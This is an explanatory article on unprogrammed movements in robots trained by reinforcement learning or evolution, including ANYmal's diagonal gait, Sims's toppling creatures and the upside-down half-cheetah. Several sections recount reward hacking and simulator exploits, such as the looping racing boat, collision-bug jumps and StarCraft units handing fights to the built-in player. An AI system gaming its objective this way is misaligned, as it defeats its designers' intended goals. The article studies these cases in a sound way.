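# Unanticipated robot behaviours: somersaults, strange gaits and other movements that nobody programmed

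## How a robot learns movements that nobody wrote

Robots that learn to move by trial and error sometimes arrive at movements that their designers neither specified nor foresaw. Some of these movements are better than anything the designers would have written, some are useless, and some work only because of a mistake in the simulator where the robot practised. In a mild example from robot football, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot 51 cm tall to play one against one. The robot learned to turn by pivoting on the corner of one foot and spinning. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, did not design that turn and thought it would be hard to script. The physical robot turned at up to 2.85 radians per second, a little under half a revolution per second, compared with 0.71 radians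 per second using the manufacturer's turning routine, which the team had tuned.

### Writing the steps or writing the score

The manufacturer's routine is a hand-written controller. An engineer specifies the path the joints follow and leaves a few numbers adjustable, in this case the length, angle and timing of the step and some joint offsets. Haarnoja and colleagues tried out settings on a real robot and kept the best. The robot walks cautiously, with its weight over its feet and its soles almost parallel to the floor. Tuning can make it walk faster, but would probably never produce a spin on the corner of a foot, because none of the adjustable numbers corresponds to that movement.

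Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. The engineer writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores what the robot does, and need not write the steps of any movement. *Penalty terms* in this formula subtract points for things like high motor torque or collisions. The engineer also writes *termination conditions*, which end an attempt early (when the robot falls, for instance), and builds the simulated ground on which the robot practises. Training produces a *policy*, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and those commands together produce the movement.

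The football policy leans forward, pushes off from the edge of the foot and lands on the heels. On the physical robot, it walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the script, and got up from the floor in 0.93 seconds, compared with 2.52. But from a standing start, both kicked the ball at about 2 metres per second.

### The training loop

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) clearly describes how such training works. The robot, a four-legged machine called ANYmal, had to follow speed and heading commands over rough ground, slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles.

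Fifty times per simulated second, the policy receives an observation: the body's speed and tilt, the joints' angles and velocities, its own previous commands, and 108 measurements of the ground nearby. It returns an action, a target angle for each joint. A conventional controller turns those targets into motor torques, the physics engine computes what happens next, and the reward function scores the result. In the version the team later ran on hardware, 4,096 simulated robots ran this loop in parallel on one graphics card.

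After 24 steps each, about half a second of simulated time, the robots have together produced 98,304 scored steps. The learning algorithm then updates the policy by adjusting the neural network's weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely in similar situations, and actions that turned out worse become less likely. All the robots continue with the updated policy, and the loop repeats. The team ran 1,500 of these updates in under 20 minutes, equivalent to about 34 days of practice for a single robot.

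An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting position to a reset. An ANYmal episode ended when the robot's body touched something, or after 20 seconds. The algorithm can learn to predict a crash, but it has no clock, so it cannot predict a time-out. At a time-out, the team therefore added an estimate of the reward that the robot would have gone on to earn. This correction raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

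Ending an episode when the robot falls saves computing time and makes the scores easier to interpret. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain the second benefit in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine learning results. The algorithm judges each action by the reward that follows it. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor until time runs out, the thrashing lowers the value assigned to the earlier good steps. Ending the episode at the fall removes this noise, but it also rules out every movement that begins with a fall, including any that would have worked.

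The ANYmal reward had nine terms. The main one, $\exp(-\lVert \mathbf{v}^* - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 / 0.25)$, was largest when the robot's velocity $\mathbf{v}$ exactly matched the commanded velocity $\mathbf{v}^*$. A perfect match gave 1, and an error of half a metre per second gave about 0.37. Other terms subtracted points for bouncing, torque, jerky commands and knocking the knees or shanks. The team added a bonus for longer steps because they thought the result looked better. No term specified a *gait*, a repeating pattern of leg movements such as a walk, trot or gallop. Training always produced a trot, but the robot often dragged a leg or held its body oddly high or low until Rudin and colleagues adjusted the weights of the terms.

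The terrain also adapts to the robot's progress. A simulated robot that walks off the edge of its patch starts the next episode on a harder one, and a robot that covers less than half the commanded distance drops back to an easier one. Stairs start with steps 5 cm high and progress to 20 cm.

The last stage is *sim-to-real transfer*, in which a policy trained in a simulator runs on a physical robot. The policy normally stops learning at this point. Friction, delays and sensor errors on the physical robot differ slightly from those in the simulator, so engineers vary such quantities during training and give the simulated robots random shoves. Without the variation and the shoves, the physical football robots fell every step or two. The physical ANYmal climbed stairs and crossed obstacles, but the team capped its speed at 0.6 metres per second because its map of the ground was poor.

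### What training adds up

Training does not maximise the reward at any single moment. It maximises a discounted sum, which Haarnoja and colleagues write as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $J(\pi)$ is its overall score, which training is meant to raise. The index $t$ counts the steps of an episode, from 0 to the last step $T$. The state $s_t$ is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, and $r(s_t)$ is the reward for being in that state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many episodes, because starting positions, shoves and the policy's random choices vary between episodes. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so multiplying a reward by $\gamma^t$ shrinks it more the later it comes.

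The ANYmal training used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 per cent of its full value, and one five seconds away for about 8 per cent. Penalties shrink in the same way, so a policy scores better by delaying them. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) found in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* that discounting alone led a policy to wait and then sprint.

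A small invented example shows how an ungainly movement can win. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a four-legged robot called Minitaur with a reward of only two terms: the distance gained in the desired direction, minus a charge for energy. Drop the energy charge and only progress is left. Now compare two movements that both end 3 metres from the start after three seconds. The first is a steady walk of 1 metre per second. The second is a headlong tumble that covers 2 metres in the first second, lies still for the next and flops forward 1 metre in the last. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, to keep the sums short, the scores are:

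- walk: $1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 2.71$
- tumble: $2 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 2.81$

The tumble scores higher. It would look ugly and damage a real machine, but the formula penalises neither. Without discounting, both movements would score 3, and the outcome would depend on which one the robot happened to find first in training. That might well be the tumble, since untrained robots fall over anyway.

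The engineer's other two tools, a penalty and a termination condition, can each reverse the result. A penalty of 0.2 for hitting the ground with the torso, applied in the first second, lowers the tumble's score to 2.61. A termination condition lowers it further. Tan and colleagues ended an episode as soon as the body tilted by more than 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Under that rule, the tumble might collect the reward for 0.3 metres before the episode stopped.

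Training does not always find the highest-scoring behaviour, however. Each update makes a small improvement to the current policy, so training can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a behaviour that no small change improves even though a very different behaviour would score higher. When Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded simulated players based only on goals scored and conceded, without separately training them to get up, the players rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. When the team added a penalty for lying on the ground and rewards for walking towards the ball, the players got up but stood still. Neither group learned to walk. The team solved the problem by training separate policies for getting up and scoring goals, then combining them.

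### Flawed rewards, flawed simulators and honest surprises

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for much the same thing, behaviour that meets the objective as literally written but misses the intended outcome.

Sometimes the fault is in the reward. Dharna and colleagues retell a standard example, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The learned policy never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, while the boat caught fire and rammed other boats. On average, the policy still scored 20 per cent higher than human players. The game ran correctly, but the designers had assumed that points would track progress round the course.

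Sometimes the fault is in the simulator. A *simulator exploit* is reward hacking that relies on an error or omission in the simulated physics, and it can happen even when the reward is sensible. The same collection includes a policy trained inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The policy found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game.

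Sometimes the robot does the task properly but in a way that nobody had thought of, so the unexpected movement is not a fault. The football robot's spin is an example, since the robot was meant to play football and turning quickly helps it do that.

Testing a movement on a physical robot can help show whether it exploits an error in the simulator or a flaw in the reward. A movement that depends on a simulator error should fail on the robot, because the error does not exist in the real world. A movement that exploits a flawed reward may work on the robot and still be useless.

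Dharna and colleagues call the line between flawed rewards and flawed environments "fuzzy", and draw it partly by how the problem was fixed. In one of their cases, policies playing the strategy game StarCraft II moved their units out of the area they controlled, and the game's competent built-in player took over and won the fight for them. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary, so the case counts as a flaw in the environment. If they had instead subtracted points for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have counted as exploiting the reward.

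The football robots' forward lean is hard to classify. During training, the policy often leaned forward when walking, which made the gait faster, but on the physical robot the same lean often ended in a fall. One could call it a good solution that failed to transfer, or a simulator exploit, since the simulated robot could lean in ways that made the real one fall. The team fixed it by adding a reward term for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright, so by the repair test the reward was at fault.

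### In what sense nobody programmed it

People often say that nobody programmed such movements, which is accurate for the movements themselves. Nobody specified a trot in the ANYmal reward or a spin in the football code.

Engineers may be unable to foresee the result even though they wrote everything else. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from a neighbouring field, in which programs improve by copying, random variation and selection. They point to a well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, nobody can tell what the outcome will be without running them. They also define surprise as a gap between the outcome and what the experimenter expected, and warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look predictable. Whether a behaviour was unanticipated therefore depends on who was doing the anticipating,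 and the evidence is usually that person's word.

Although nobody programmed the movement itself, people chose the conditions that produced it: the body, the range of each joint, the reward, the cut-offs, the ground and the physics. Changing any of these can change the movement. Tan and colleagues got a slow walk in the standard simulator, but the physical Minitaur fell down at once. They then gave the simulator a better model of the motors and a realistic delay in the sensors. With the same reward, most training runs now produced a gallop, which worked on the physical robot. When Rudin and colleagues moved their set-up from four-legged robots to Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, they got a walking gait only after adding a reward for standing on one foot.

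Engineers also choose which learned policies to use. The ANYmal policy that reached the hardware came after others that dragged a leg, and when a training run takes only 20 minutes, a team can reject many policies. Programmers may also specify more of one movement than another in the same robot. The football robot's way of getting up from the floor began as three poses that Haarnoja and colleagues took from the manufacturer's script.

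## Simulated bodies that fall or somersault instead of walking

Training could not change the bodies of ANYmal and the football robot. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, used a search to design the bodies as well. His simulated creatures were made of rigid blocks, and he wanted some of them to travel over land. The early ones grew tall and stiff, and fell over.

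### Karl Sims's falling towers

Sims used artificial evolution. Each creature grew from coded instructions, its "genes", which described the blocks, the joints between them and a small network that turned sensor readings into joint forces. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a short film with an accompanying page, outlines the procedure. The computer tested a population of typically 300 creatures on a task, kept the most successful fifth, and copied, combined and randomly mutated their genes to make the next generation. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations. The formula that ranks the creatures, called a *fitness function*, serves the same purpose as a reward function in reinforcement learning.

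Sims scored each land creature on its average speed along the ground over a trial of ten simulated seconds, according to Lehman and colleagues. He had hoped for limbs or snake-like pushing, but he got tall, rigid bodies that toppled as soon as the trial began, turning the energy stored in their height into forward motion. Some went into a somersault, which kept them moving forward for longer.

A little geometry shows why this paid so well. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from Sims's experiments. Take a rigid tower whose centre of mass is at height $h$, and suppose that its foot stays where it is while it falls. By the time the tower lies flat, its centre of mass has moved forward by $h$. Over a trial of length $T$, the average speed is therefore

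$$\bar{v} = \frac{h}{T}$$

With its centre 10 metres up, the tower averages 1 metre per second over a ten-second trial without taking a step, which is faster than the football robot's learned walk. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, provided it finishes falling in time, so every small increase in height brings a small increase in fitness. Selection can therefore easily produce taller towers gradually, whereas a walking body scores little until its legs and controller suit each other.

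If the tower kept turning in a somersault until it stood on its other end, its centre would travel another 10 metres and the score would double. A real impact would absorb much of the energy needed for a full turn, but even part of a turn adds distance.

The length of the trial matters too. Over 100 seconds, the same tower averages only 0.1 metres per second, and a creature that shuffles along at 0.2 beats it. In the earlier example, the tumble beat the walk because discounting made early progress worth more. Sims's measure had no discounting, and the tower did well because ten seconds is too short for a slower creature that keeps moving to catch up with one that can move only once.

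The fall obeyed the laws of physics, since a real tower would also topple. Some of Sims's other creatures exploited errors in the simulator. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the calculation of their motion added up and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, triggering a collision bug that threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that more realistic ways of moving evolved after Sims patched these errors. The falling towers needed a different remedy because they involved no such error.

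Before scoring a creature, Sims ran the simulation without friction or joint forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. Frictionless ground cannot push sideways, so a tall creature's centre of mass drops straight down and gains no distance. When friction was restored and the scored trial began, the creature had already collapsed and could no longer gain distance by falling. Swimming creatures posed a similar problem because they could have scored well with a single push at the start, so Sims gave more weight to their speed near the end of the trial.

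These changes ruled out falling but did not specify how to walk, so the creatures moved in different ways. Some shuffled or hobbled, some inched along like caterpillars, some hopped, and some wagged a limb in the air so that the body rocked forward. Sims called all of these movements walking, but said he used the word loosely.

### A jump scored by the wrong block

Lehman and colleagues recount that Peter Krcah later encountered the somersault while trying to breed jumping creatures in a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were reasonable creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, the search produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

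Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing. But some very tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before, until he watched them and saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

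Krcah's formula mistakenly measured the height of one particular block, which could rise without the rest of the body leaving the floor. Sims had scored jumps by the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at the moment, a creature scores nothing for raising a foot while its head is on the ground.

### Learners that redesign their own bodies

Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, brought a milder version of this freedom into reinforcement learning by letting training adjust the body's dimensions along with the weights of the policy's neural network. In each round, his program drew 192 combinations of body and policy at random around a current average, tested each one 16 times in simulation, and moved the average towards those that scored well.

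Ha kept every dimension between 25 and 175 per cent of its original value. In one test, a four-legged body called the Ant, with 36 adjustable dimensions, had to travel forward. Over ten separate training runs, the Ant averaged 3,139 points with its original body and 5,267 with a redesigned one. Even the worst run with redesign beat the best run without it. In the run Ha describes in most detail, nearly all the leg parts grew longer and all of them grew thinner. Several ended up close to the limits, at about a quarter of their original thickness and more than 170 per cent of their original length, so both the limits and the task shaped the new body.

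A two-legged walker with a fixed body learned to skip across gently uneven ground. With adjustable legs, it bounced along on them like a pair of springs, but its score rose only slightly, from 347 to 359. Adjusting the legs helped more on a course with obstacles and pits, where it cut the time needed to solve the task from 40 hours to 12 on the same kind of computer.

When Ha removed the limits, tall bodies that fell over appeared again. Early in training, the walker usually grew long rear legs, which let it tumble further along the course. With another way of scaling the body, training produced an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit, which was scored as solving the task. Citing the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Ha warns that a search over all possible bodies can easily produce unusable designs. Later work leaves the designer some control. The method in *Evolution-Based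 Shape and Behavior Co-Design of Virtual Agents* (Wang, Benes and colleagues, 2024) lets the user mark leg parts that must not evolve or set the range within which they may change.

### The half-cheetah that ran on its back

A simulated robot that cannot change its body can still end up upside down. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a video of this happening to the half-cheetah, a standard test body in simulated robotics that has two legs and cannot move sideways. The half-cheetah is rewarded for its velocity. Irpan wanted it to run on its feet, but in the video it drives itself forward while lying on its back.

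The video shows the outcome of training. Irpan offers what he calls his "best guess" about how training got there, and all five steps below are his conjecture:

1. Early in training the policy moves more or less at random, and falling forward earns more than standing still.
2. Updates make the fall more frequent, until the policy falls forward every time.
3. From the fall, a single burst of strong force produces a backflip, which earns slightly more.
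4. The policy repeats the backflip until that, too, becomes a fixed habit.
5. The half-cheetah now always ends up on its back. Learning to push itself along in that position is easier than learning to get up and run.

The guess is plausible because each step improves on the one before. A backflip only had to score slightly higher than a fall when the policy was already making the body fall, so nobody had to reward backflips specifically.

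Irpan treats the result as a local optimum, like the simulated footballers' habit of rolling to the ball. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the policy's neural network and $J(\theta)$ for its overall score. The weights $\theta^*$ are a local optimum if there is some distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

$$J(\theta) \le J(\theta^*) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert < \varepsilon$$

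In other words, no small change to the weights raises the score. If the inequality holds for all weights, $\theta^*$ is a global optimum.

A half-cheetah that slides along on its back can get stuck moving that way, as some invented speeds show. Suppose it slides at 2 metres per second and could reach 5 with a well-trained upright run. A policy that spends part of each episode trying and failing to turn over averages 1, and one that gets up but has not yet learned to run averages 0.5. To get from 2 to 5, training would have to pass through these slower policies, but the algorithm works by making small improvements. When the first attempt to turn over lowers the score, the next update makes another attempt less likely.

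Irpan puts more stress on a second difficulty, which is that the policy produces its own training data. Once it flips every time, nearly all the data describe a body on its back, and the algorithm gets very little evidence about the reward for running upright. A policy that tries too many new things collects mostly useless data, while one that tries too few gets stuck in whatever it learned first. Irpan gives a plainer example with a simulated two-part arm that had to reach a target. In one failed run, the network's random starting weights made it command nearly full force at the joints, so the arm spun wildly. Stopping it would have taken several unusual commands in a row, which the policy never issued in that run.

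It is not certain that the half-cheetah was in a local optimum. Irpan had a video and an explanation that fits it, but he does not report measuring the scores of nearby policies, and longer training might have got the half-cheetah back on its feet. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* also uses the label cautiously, describing the flailing arms of another team's simulated humanoid as a "probable local optimum".

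There is some indirect evidence that training on these tasks can get stuck in local optima. *Benchmarking Recent Progress in Deep RL for Continuous Control* (2017), a blog post about a set of standard tasks, says the locomotion tasks, including the half-cheetah's, have quite a few local minima, which are the same thing with the sign of the score reversed. Irpan also cites a published half-cheetah experiment, with a different algorithm and a sparser reward, in which about a quarter of ten runs earned almost nothing, although the runs differed only in their random numbers. One would expect this if early luck decides where training gets stuck, but it doesn't show that any of those runs ended in a flip.

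Irpan distinguishes such poor local optima from reward hacking, which he takes to mean a clever solution that scores higher than the one the designer intended. He considers poor local optima much more common. The two problems need different fixes. Searching harder with the original measure would probably have given Sims taller towers, so he had to change the trial. The half-cheetah would already earn more reward for a fast upright run, assuming that such a run is faster than sliding on its back, so a search that explored better could find it with the reward unchanged.

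Changing the rules can also help. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and ended the episode whenever the robot flipped over. It also multiplied the reward by a measure of how upright the torso was, which turns negative when the robot is upside down. Rules like these would give the half-cheetah no chance to practise moving on its back.

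Some learners can get off their backs. In *DayDreamer* (2022), a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, learned without any simulator to roll off its back, stand up and walk. It managed the roll within five minutes and did the whole sequence consistently after an hour. The A1 was trained to do all three, whereas the half-cheetah was rewarded only for speed. The A1 could also recover more easily by rolling sideways, while the half-cheetah, confined to a vertical plane, would have to flip back over its head or tail. The two also learned with different algorithms, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

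### Where the somersaulting robot comes from

People often tell a story about a legged robot that had to reach a goal quickly and began to somersault because that was faster. There appears to be no first-hand account of a physical robot learning to do this on its own.

The closest documented case is Sims's simulated creatures, which evolved with bodies that were free to grow. Sims selected them for speed and gave them no goal to reach. In 1994 he wrote only that creatures could reach high speeds by falling over. The somersaults entered the published record later, in a 2018 account by Lehman and colleagues. Sims co-wrote that account, which gives it good authority, although he was looking back more than twenty years. His own page also links to a blooper reel of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat.

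The other cases each match part of the story. Irpan's half-cheetah had a fixed body and learned by reinforcement learning, but it was also simulated, and the backflip is part of his reconstruction of what happened. Ha's tall walker did have an exit to reach, and it got there by falling. The popular version may well be a blend of these cases. Details do change in the retelling. In one version, Sims limited how tall his creatures could grow, but the remedy he described was to let them collapse before scoring began.

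Physical robots can somersault, which perhaps makes the story easier to believe, but in the documented examples people intended the flip. A four-legged robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did a backflip in 2019 using a controller that engineers had specified by hand, as O'Flaherty (2022) notes in *Robot cheetah teaches itself to run*. The robot learned to run by trial and error three years later. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a one-legged hopping robot flip, with a reward written for that purpose.

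## ANYmal: a four-legged robot given a place and a deadline

Sims's towers and the upside-down half-cheetah existed only in simulation. ANYmal is a physical machine, so a movement that scores well but slams its feet into the floor can break a motor. In 2021 it learned to match a commanded speed, a task called velocity tracking, and it always trotted. Velocity tracking suits flat ground better than gaps. To jump a gap, the robot has to leap forward and then slow down on the far side, and it loses points for both. It also loses points for slowing down where the footing is dangerous.

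In 2022 Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal to reach a target position within a set time. The policy receives the target's position and the time remaining, and can use any speed, path or gait to get there. Engineers usually have a separate planner draw a path and turn it into speed commands, but here one neural network both found a way round obstacles and controlled the robot's movement.

### A reward for the last second

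An episode lasts six seconds. The target lies between 1 and 5 metres from the start, in a random direction, and for the first five seconds the task reward is zero. In the last second it is

$$r_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{T_r} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \lVert \mathbf{x}_b - \mathbf{x}_b^* \rVert^2} \quad \text{if } t > T - T_r$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_b$ is the position of the robot's body and $\mathbf{x}_b^*$ is the target. The time since the start is $t$, the length of the episode is $T$ (six seconds), and $T_r$ is the length of the window in which the reward is available (one second). With these settings, the reward depends only on distance:

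| Distance from the target | Task reward |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 |
| 0.5 m | 0.80 |
| 1 m | 0.50 |
| 5 m | 0.04 |

Far from the target, the task reward barely changes with distance. Moving from 5 metres away to 4 raises it from 0.04 to 0.06, which gives an untrained policy little to learn from. Rudin and colleagues therefore added a temporary bonus for moving towards the target. The bonus was the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the target, so it depended on the robot's direction but not its speed. They removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum.

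Five penalties apply during the whole episode:

$$r_{\text{penalties}} = -c_1 \lVert \ddot{\mathbf{q}} \rVert^2 - c_2 \lVert \boldsymbol{\tau} \rVert^2 - c_3 N_c - c_4 \lVert \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{a}_{-1} \rVert^2 - c_5 \sum_{\text{feet}} \lVert \ddot{\mathbf{x}}_f \rVert^2$$

The constants $c_1$ to $c_5$ set how much each one weighs. In order, the terms subtract points for:

- joint accelerations $\ddot{\mathbf{q}}$
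- joint torques $\boldsymbol{\tau}$
- the number of collisions $N_c$
- abrupt changes between the previous command $\mathbf{a}_{-1}$ and the current one $\mathbf{a}$
- accelerations of the feet $\ddot{\mathbf{x}}_f$, a term the team introduced to reduce hard, noisy impacts with the ground.

Under velocity tracking, these penalties conflict with the task, because a smoother or gentler movement often strays from the commanded speed. With a deadline, the robot gets the same task reward for a slow detour as for a straight dash, as long as it arrives in time and stays there, so the penalties determine which scores higher overall.

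The drawback is that the policy is rewarded only at the end of an episode, and only if the robot hasn't crashed by then. Rudin and colleagues found training less stable than with velocity tracking, and changing only the random numbers could make a run fail. They doubled the number of steps each robot took between updates and cut the episode from 20 seconds to six. They also dropped the correction for time-outs that the 2021 training had needed, because the learning algorithm now received the episode time as an input. A run took about an hour.

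### Lunging, waiting and rushing

If the reward window is too short, the policy learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. With a window of a fiftieth of a second, for example, a robot flying over the target head first would score as well as one standing on it, and the simulator would reset before the crash could lower its score. A physical robot would hit the floor. A window of one second makes the robot stop at the target in a stable position.

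Discounting made the robot wait and then sprint. The task reward always comes at the end, so its discounted value is the same however the robot gets there, and moving late reduces only the discounted value of the penalties.

Some illustrative numbers show how strong this effect is. Suppose the robot has five seconds to cover 5 metres, the penalty per second equals the square of its speed, and the discount factor is 0.6 per second, close to the value in the 2021 training. One policy walks at a steady 1 metre per second. The other waits for three seconds and then runs at 2.5 metres per second for two. Their discounted penalties are:

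- steady walk: $1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + 0.130 \approx 2.31$
- wait and sprint: $0 + 0 + 0 + 6.25 \times 0.216 + 6.25 \times 0.130 \approx 2.16$

Without discounting, the robot would lose 12.5 points by sprinting and 5 by walking. With discounting, it loses fewer points by sprinting. Discounting favours a late start here, unlike in the tumble example, because the robot loses points along the way and gains none.

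The learning algorithm needs the discount for stability, so Rudin and colleagues kept it and added a small penalty whenever the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 per second for standing still adds about 0.39 to the total penalty for waiting, which brings it to 2.55 and makes the steady walk the better choice again. Standing at the target still carries no penalty, so a robot can arrive early and wait there. In principle a robot could avoid the penalty by creeping at 0.11 metres per second, but the team does not report seeing this.

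A third kind of bad behaviour comes from the more obvious reward, which scores the distance to the target throughout the episode. The robot loses points for every moment away from the target, so the best policy gets there as fast as it can. Suppose two robots start immediately, travel 5 metres at the same two speeds as before, and then stand at the target. Ignoring penalties and discounting, if the reward covers all six seconds, the robot that walks at 1 metre per second scores about 0.40 and the one that runs at 2.5 metres per second scores about 0.76. Both score 1 if only the last second counts.

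Larger penalties on speed and torque would restrain the robot, but engineers would have to find a new balance for each case. Scoring distance throughout also penalises a robot for slowing down or going round an obstacle. Rudin and colleagues trained such a policy for comparison but did not run it on the real robot, because its aggressive motions could have caused damage.

### Three rewards on six terrains

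The team compared the three reward designs in simulation, training a policy on one type of terrain at a time. The robots had to cross four metres within eight seconds. The table gives the hardest version of each terrain that a policy crossed in at least 95 per cent of attempts.

| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Distance scored throughout | Distance scored at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of a step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
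| Slope, angle | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk round, length | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The policy scored on its final distance from the target beat the velocity-tracking policy on all six terrains, by a modest margin on slopes and a huge one on gaps and pits. It also faced a stricter test. It had to finish within half a metre of its target without crashing, while the velocity-tracking policy passed if it got 4 metres forward, even if it crashed afterwards.

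The comparison has weak points. The velocity-tracking policy received a constant command of 1 metre per second straight ahead, so in the obstacle test it had to do work that a separate planner would normally do. The policy scored on distance throughout was not tuned separately. Rudin and colleagues write that it beat velocity tracking on most terrains, but their figures show it ahead on three out of six. The gap and pit results are more convincing than the obstacle results, since no planner could get a trotting robot out of a pit nearly a metre deep by choosing a better path.

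### A diagonal gait in a random direction

On flat ground, the new policy made the robot move diagonally, with a three-phase gait instead of a trot. A trot keeps the body moving at a nearly constant speed, which is rewarded in velocity tracking but not when the robot has a deadline. When the robot headed towards its front left, the right hind foot touched down first, then the left hind and right front feet together, and then the left front foot briefly. Rudin and colleagues suggest that ANYmal probably has its longest reach and greatest power along a diagonal because of the way its legs and motors are arranged.

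The robot also took larger steps, even though its reward did not include the bonus used in 2021. A robot that has to hold a constant speed does better with many small steps, but this one could speed up and slow down within each step.

To measure energy use, the team had to make a robot trained to meet a deadline walk indefinitely. They kept the target 3 metres ahead of it and held the time remaining constant. The robot kept walking, although it had never trained in that situation, and setting a shorter time made it go faster. The same method let an operator steer the robot with a joystick.

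The team estimated energy use from the sum of squared motor torques per metre, which is proportional to the heat lost in the motors and leaves out other uses of power. In simulation, over 100 metres of flat ground, the velocity-tracking policy used more energy by this measure than the other two at low speeds, and all three were similar at high speeds. The policy that scored distance throughout used slightly less than the deadline policy when moving fast, which is what it had trained to do. On the physical robot, over 5 metres, torques were higher than in simulation, but the deadline policy again used less energy than velocity tracking at low speed and about the same at high speed.

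Each policy learned to walk in only one diagonal direction, and turned the robot round when the target lay to the side or behind. The direction varied at random from one training run to the next. ANYmal is nearly symmetrical from left to right and from front to back, so its four diagonals should be about equally good. Chance early in training probably decides between them. Rudin and colleagues describe the result as a very attractive local minimum. The policy can reach any target by turning first, so training does little to push it towards a second way of walking. However, a robot that has to go back and forth wastes time turning.

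### On the physical robot

The physical ANYmal climbed stairs at high speed, found its way round obstacles, jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed a 0.55-metre-high box. The simulated records were much larger, at 1.2 metres for the gap and 0.95 metres for the pit. For practical reasons, the team did not attempt the hardest terrains.

The robot succeeded on stairs about as often as in simulation, but less often on harder terrain. Rudin and colleagues blame the software that estimates the robot's position and maps the ground, which was not designed for jumping or climbing. To climb the box, the robot needed a motion capture system, which tracks its position with external cameras. So the climb shows that the learned movement worked on real motors and a real box, but not that the robot could have done it outside a laboratory.

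Fast movements also exposed an error in the neural network that the team used to simulate the motors. At top speed, the network allowed higher torques than a real motor can produce. A policy could have learned jumps that depended on those torques, so the team capped the torque according to motor speed.

### What Rudin and colleagues had foreseen

The team wanted the robot to climb, although this looks like the most surprising result. They made the pit too deep to step out of so that they could explore the use of body parts other than the feet, and they describe the sequence they had in mind, in which the robot gets its front feet up first and then pushes with its back knees. Nobody scripted the series of joint movements and contacts. The robot earned no reward for using its knees, and the collision penalty probably discouraged it, but the robot earned almost none of the task reward if it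 stayed stuck in the pit.

Rudin and colleagues foresaw the rushing, though they didn't want it. They derive it from control theory, where the fastest way to reach a target is often to apply full force in one direction and then in the other. This gave them reason to expect rushing from any reward that counts every moment.

There is a stronger case for calling the waiting unanticipated, since the team describes it as an "unintended effect" of discounting. Nobody asked for the diagonal gait or the fixed direction either. The team expected that dropping the speed command would allow gaits other than a trot, but no term of the reward referred to diagonal movement, and they explained the gait only after seeing it.

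### Climbing in both directions

The paper ends with four problems: unstable training, the fixed direction, the lack of smooth movement through a series of targets, and the dependence on position estimates and maps. Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023) worked on three in *ANYmal Parkour*. They kept the place and the deadline, added a final direction for the robot to face, and trained five separate skills: walking, jumping, climbing up, climbing down and crouching. Another policy chose a skill five times a second and gave it a nearby target and a deadline. The robot's cameras and laser scanner supplied the map, so it no longer needed motion capture. The physical robot crossed courses of boxes, gaps and tables at up to 2 metres per second.

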